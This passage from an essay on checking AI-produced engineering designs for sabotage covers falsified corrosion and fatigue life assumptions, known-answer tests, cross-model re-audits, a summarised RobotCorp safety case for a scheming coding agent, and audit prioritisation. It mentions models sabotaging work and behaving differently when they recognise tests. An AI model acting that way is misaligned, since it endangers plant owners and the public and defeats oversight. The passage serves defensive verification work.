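A saboteur might also falsify only a few designs. Suppose that five of the 500 components have the short life and the rest are sound. A clean record is then 0.98 times as likely after five years as if all 500 were sound, and 0.73 times as likely after ten. The other 495 components provide almost no evidence about these five. A random check of 50 designs has only a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Owners therefore need to check each of the designs that could do the most harm, however good the AI's general record is.

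### The model changes before its designs age

AI companies replace their models much faster than steel corrodes. Anthropic offered Claude 2 to business customers for two years, from July 2023 to July 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025. Two years after a model's release, even components that entered service on release day would have reached only the top row of the table above. By the time a model's failure-free record is long enough to be useful evidence about that model, engineers will probably be using a successor.

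A new model does not automatically inherit its predecessor's record. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period of use without failure seems able to rule this out. Salako and Zhao describe later methods that let an old system's record count towards its replacement if there is evidence that the replacement is no worse. Engineering benchmarks may supply such evidence about a new model's skill, but not about its inclination to sabotage.

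### Evidence that arrives sooner

Physical measurements can make a short record useful. If 500 copies of the vessel with the 13 mm wall all lost 0.3 mm a year instead of the assumed 0.1, probably none would have leaked after two years, but the average wall would be 0.4 mm thinner than predicted. With the measurement errors assumed earlier, this gap is about 25 times the standard deviation of the average, so the owners would almost certainly notice it unless their gauges shared a fault. If only five vessels were losing metal this fast, the gap in each would be just over one standard deviation for a single vessel, and the owners would have to measure each vessel more often or at more points to detect it.

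Tests with known answers are faster still. A checker can ask the AI for the corrosion rate in plants whose owners have decades of unpublished thickness readings, then compare its answers with the readings. Each test is complete as soon as the checker marks it, so the rule of three applies directly, and 300 independent tests without a dangerously low answer would support an upper limit of 1% on the rate of such answers. But the model may behave differently if it recognises the test, and new plants may differ from those with long records. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and the same difficulty arises with designs.

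Owners can also have later models re-audit archived designs by estimating each corrosion rate without seeing the old figure. The audit costs little enough to repeat whenever a better model appears, and a model from a different company is less likely to share the first one's errors. But the audit would raise many false alarms. If honest estimates vary as much as assumed earlier, and the two models' errors are independent, the old rate will be half the new one or less in about 24% of honest designs, or 120 out of 500. A disagreement should therefore lead to a thickness reading or a specialist's opinion before anyone blames the designer.

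Another option is to limit how many designs depend on an unproven model. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme for self-driving cars in which a small fleet builds up safe experience before a larger one follows. Cars gain experience quickly, but waiting for vessels to leak would take longer than the model is in use, so each stage would have to depend on early wall measurements.

### RobotCorp and the products already shipped

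An owner who finds that an AI has sabotaged something needs to do more than stop using it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine why in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. One of them led the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case discussed earlier. They imagine a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people, and draft a safety case for letting an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 write the robots' software.

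The main claim is that the agent has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The claim covers three months of the agent's use, but it counts harm over the whole lifetime of the products containing the agent's code. A vessel's 20-year design life spans 80 such periods.

The claim also applies only to a stated model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but cannot add it to the product until RobotCorp has repeated its tests. This deals with turnover for future work but not for work already done.

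If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent, traces everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version and removes that work from software still in preparation. This does not change the code in robots that customers already own. Barrett and colleagues accept this gap and rely on other layers to reduce the harm. Checks before release should limit how much bad code ships, and physical limits on the robot should stop some of the rest from hurting anyone. A confirmed detection also triggers an audit of every shipped version containing the agent's work, and RobotCorp recalls the robots or repairs them in the field if a version fails. Barrett and colleagues record whatever these measures miss as residual risk.

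None of these controls has been tested. The safety case marks nearly all the evidence for them as still to be gathered, and Barrett and colleagues changed the decision it supports from deploying the agent to funding further work. In one proposed measurement, RobotCorp would plant known bad changes and count how many its checks catch, at a false-alarm rate its staff can tolerate. This would suit engineering review well. A design office could plant false life assumptions, as long as it removed them before anyone built from the drawings.

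The physical backstop protects less well against degradation. RobotCorp's robots would have limits that the agent's code cannot override. The nearest equivalent on a pressure vessel is the relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. But if corrosion has made the wall too weak for its design pressure, the vessel may burst before the valve opens. A recall is also harder, because thickening a wall means shutting down the plant, whereas a company can often send new software over a network.

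On the other hand, slow damage gives later reviewers more time to find and correct a false allowance. Even if all 500 components in the fatigue example have the short life, an owner who discovers the error in year 5 can prevent nearly all the failures. If an audit finds the true corrosion rate in year 3, the owner of the vessel with the 13 mm wall has seven years to plan a repair. The extra time helps only if someone keeps checking after the first review and knows which designs the model produced.

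### Which designs to reopen

An owner may have hundreds of designs from a suspect model and can't recheck them all at once. The owner should first list the service-life assumptions rather than the vessels, because one corrosion rate may appear in 40 designs and need only one check. When a check finds a false rate, the owner should reopen every design that used the same source, model version or simulation program. Vessels whose own thickness readings already confirm the assumed rate can wait, whoever designed them.

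The next step is to work out how soon each remaining vessel would reach its required thickness if it were corroding much faster than assumed. Suppose it is year 5, and nobody has measured either of the two example vessels since they were new. The one with the 2 mm allowance needs attention first, because at three times the assumed corrosion rate it would reach its required thickness more than three years before the one with the 3 mm allowance.

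For less urgent designs, the owner can compare the cost of an audit with the harm it might prevent. Reopening a design is worthwhile if

p × q × H > cost of the audit

where p is the chance that the allowance is dangerously low, q is the chance that the audit finds the problem in time, and H is the cost of a failure. With made-up values of 1% for p and 50% for q, a $2,000 audit is worthwhile for a vessel whose failure would cost $5 million, because the expected saving is $25,000. It isn't worthwhile for a water tank whose failure would cost $100,000, where the expected saving is only $500.

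The owner should also audit a small random sample of designs, including water tanks, to estimate p. If one design in a sample of ten is bad, an extension of the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for a perfect record gives a 2/12 chance, about 17%, that the next one is bad. The expected saving from auditing the water tank then rises to about $8,300, so the tank is worth reopening as well.
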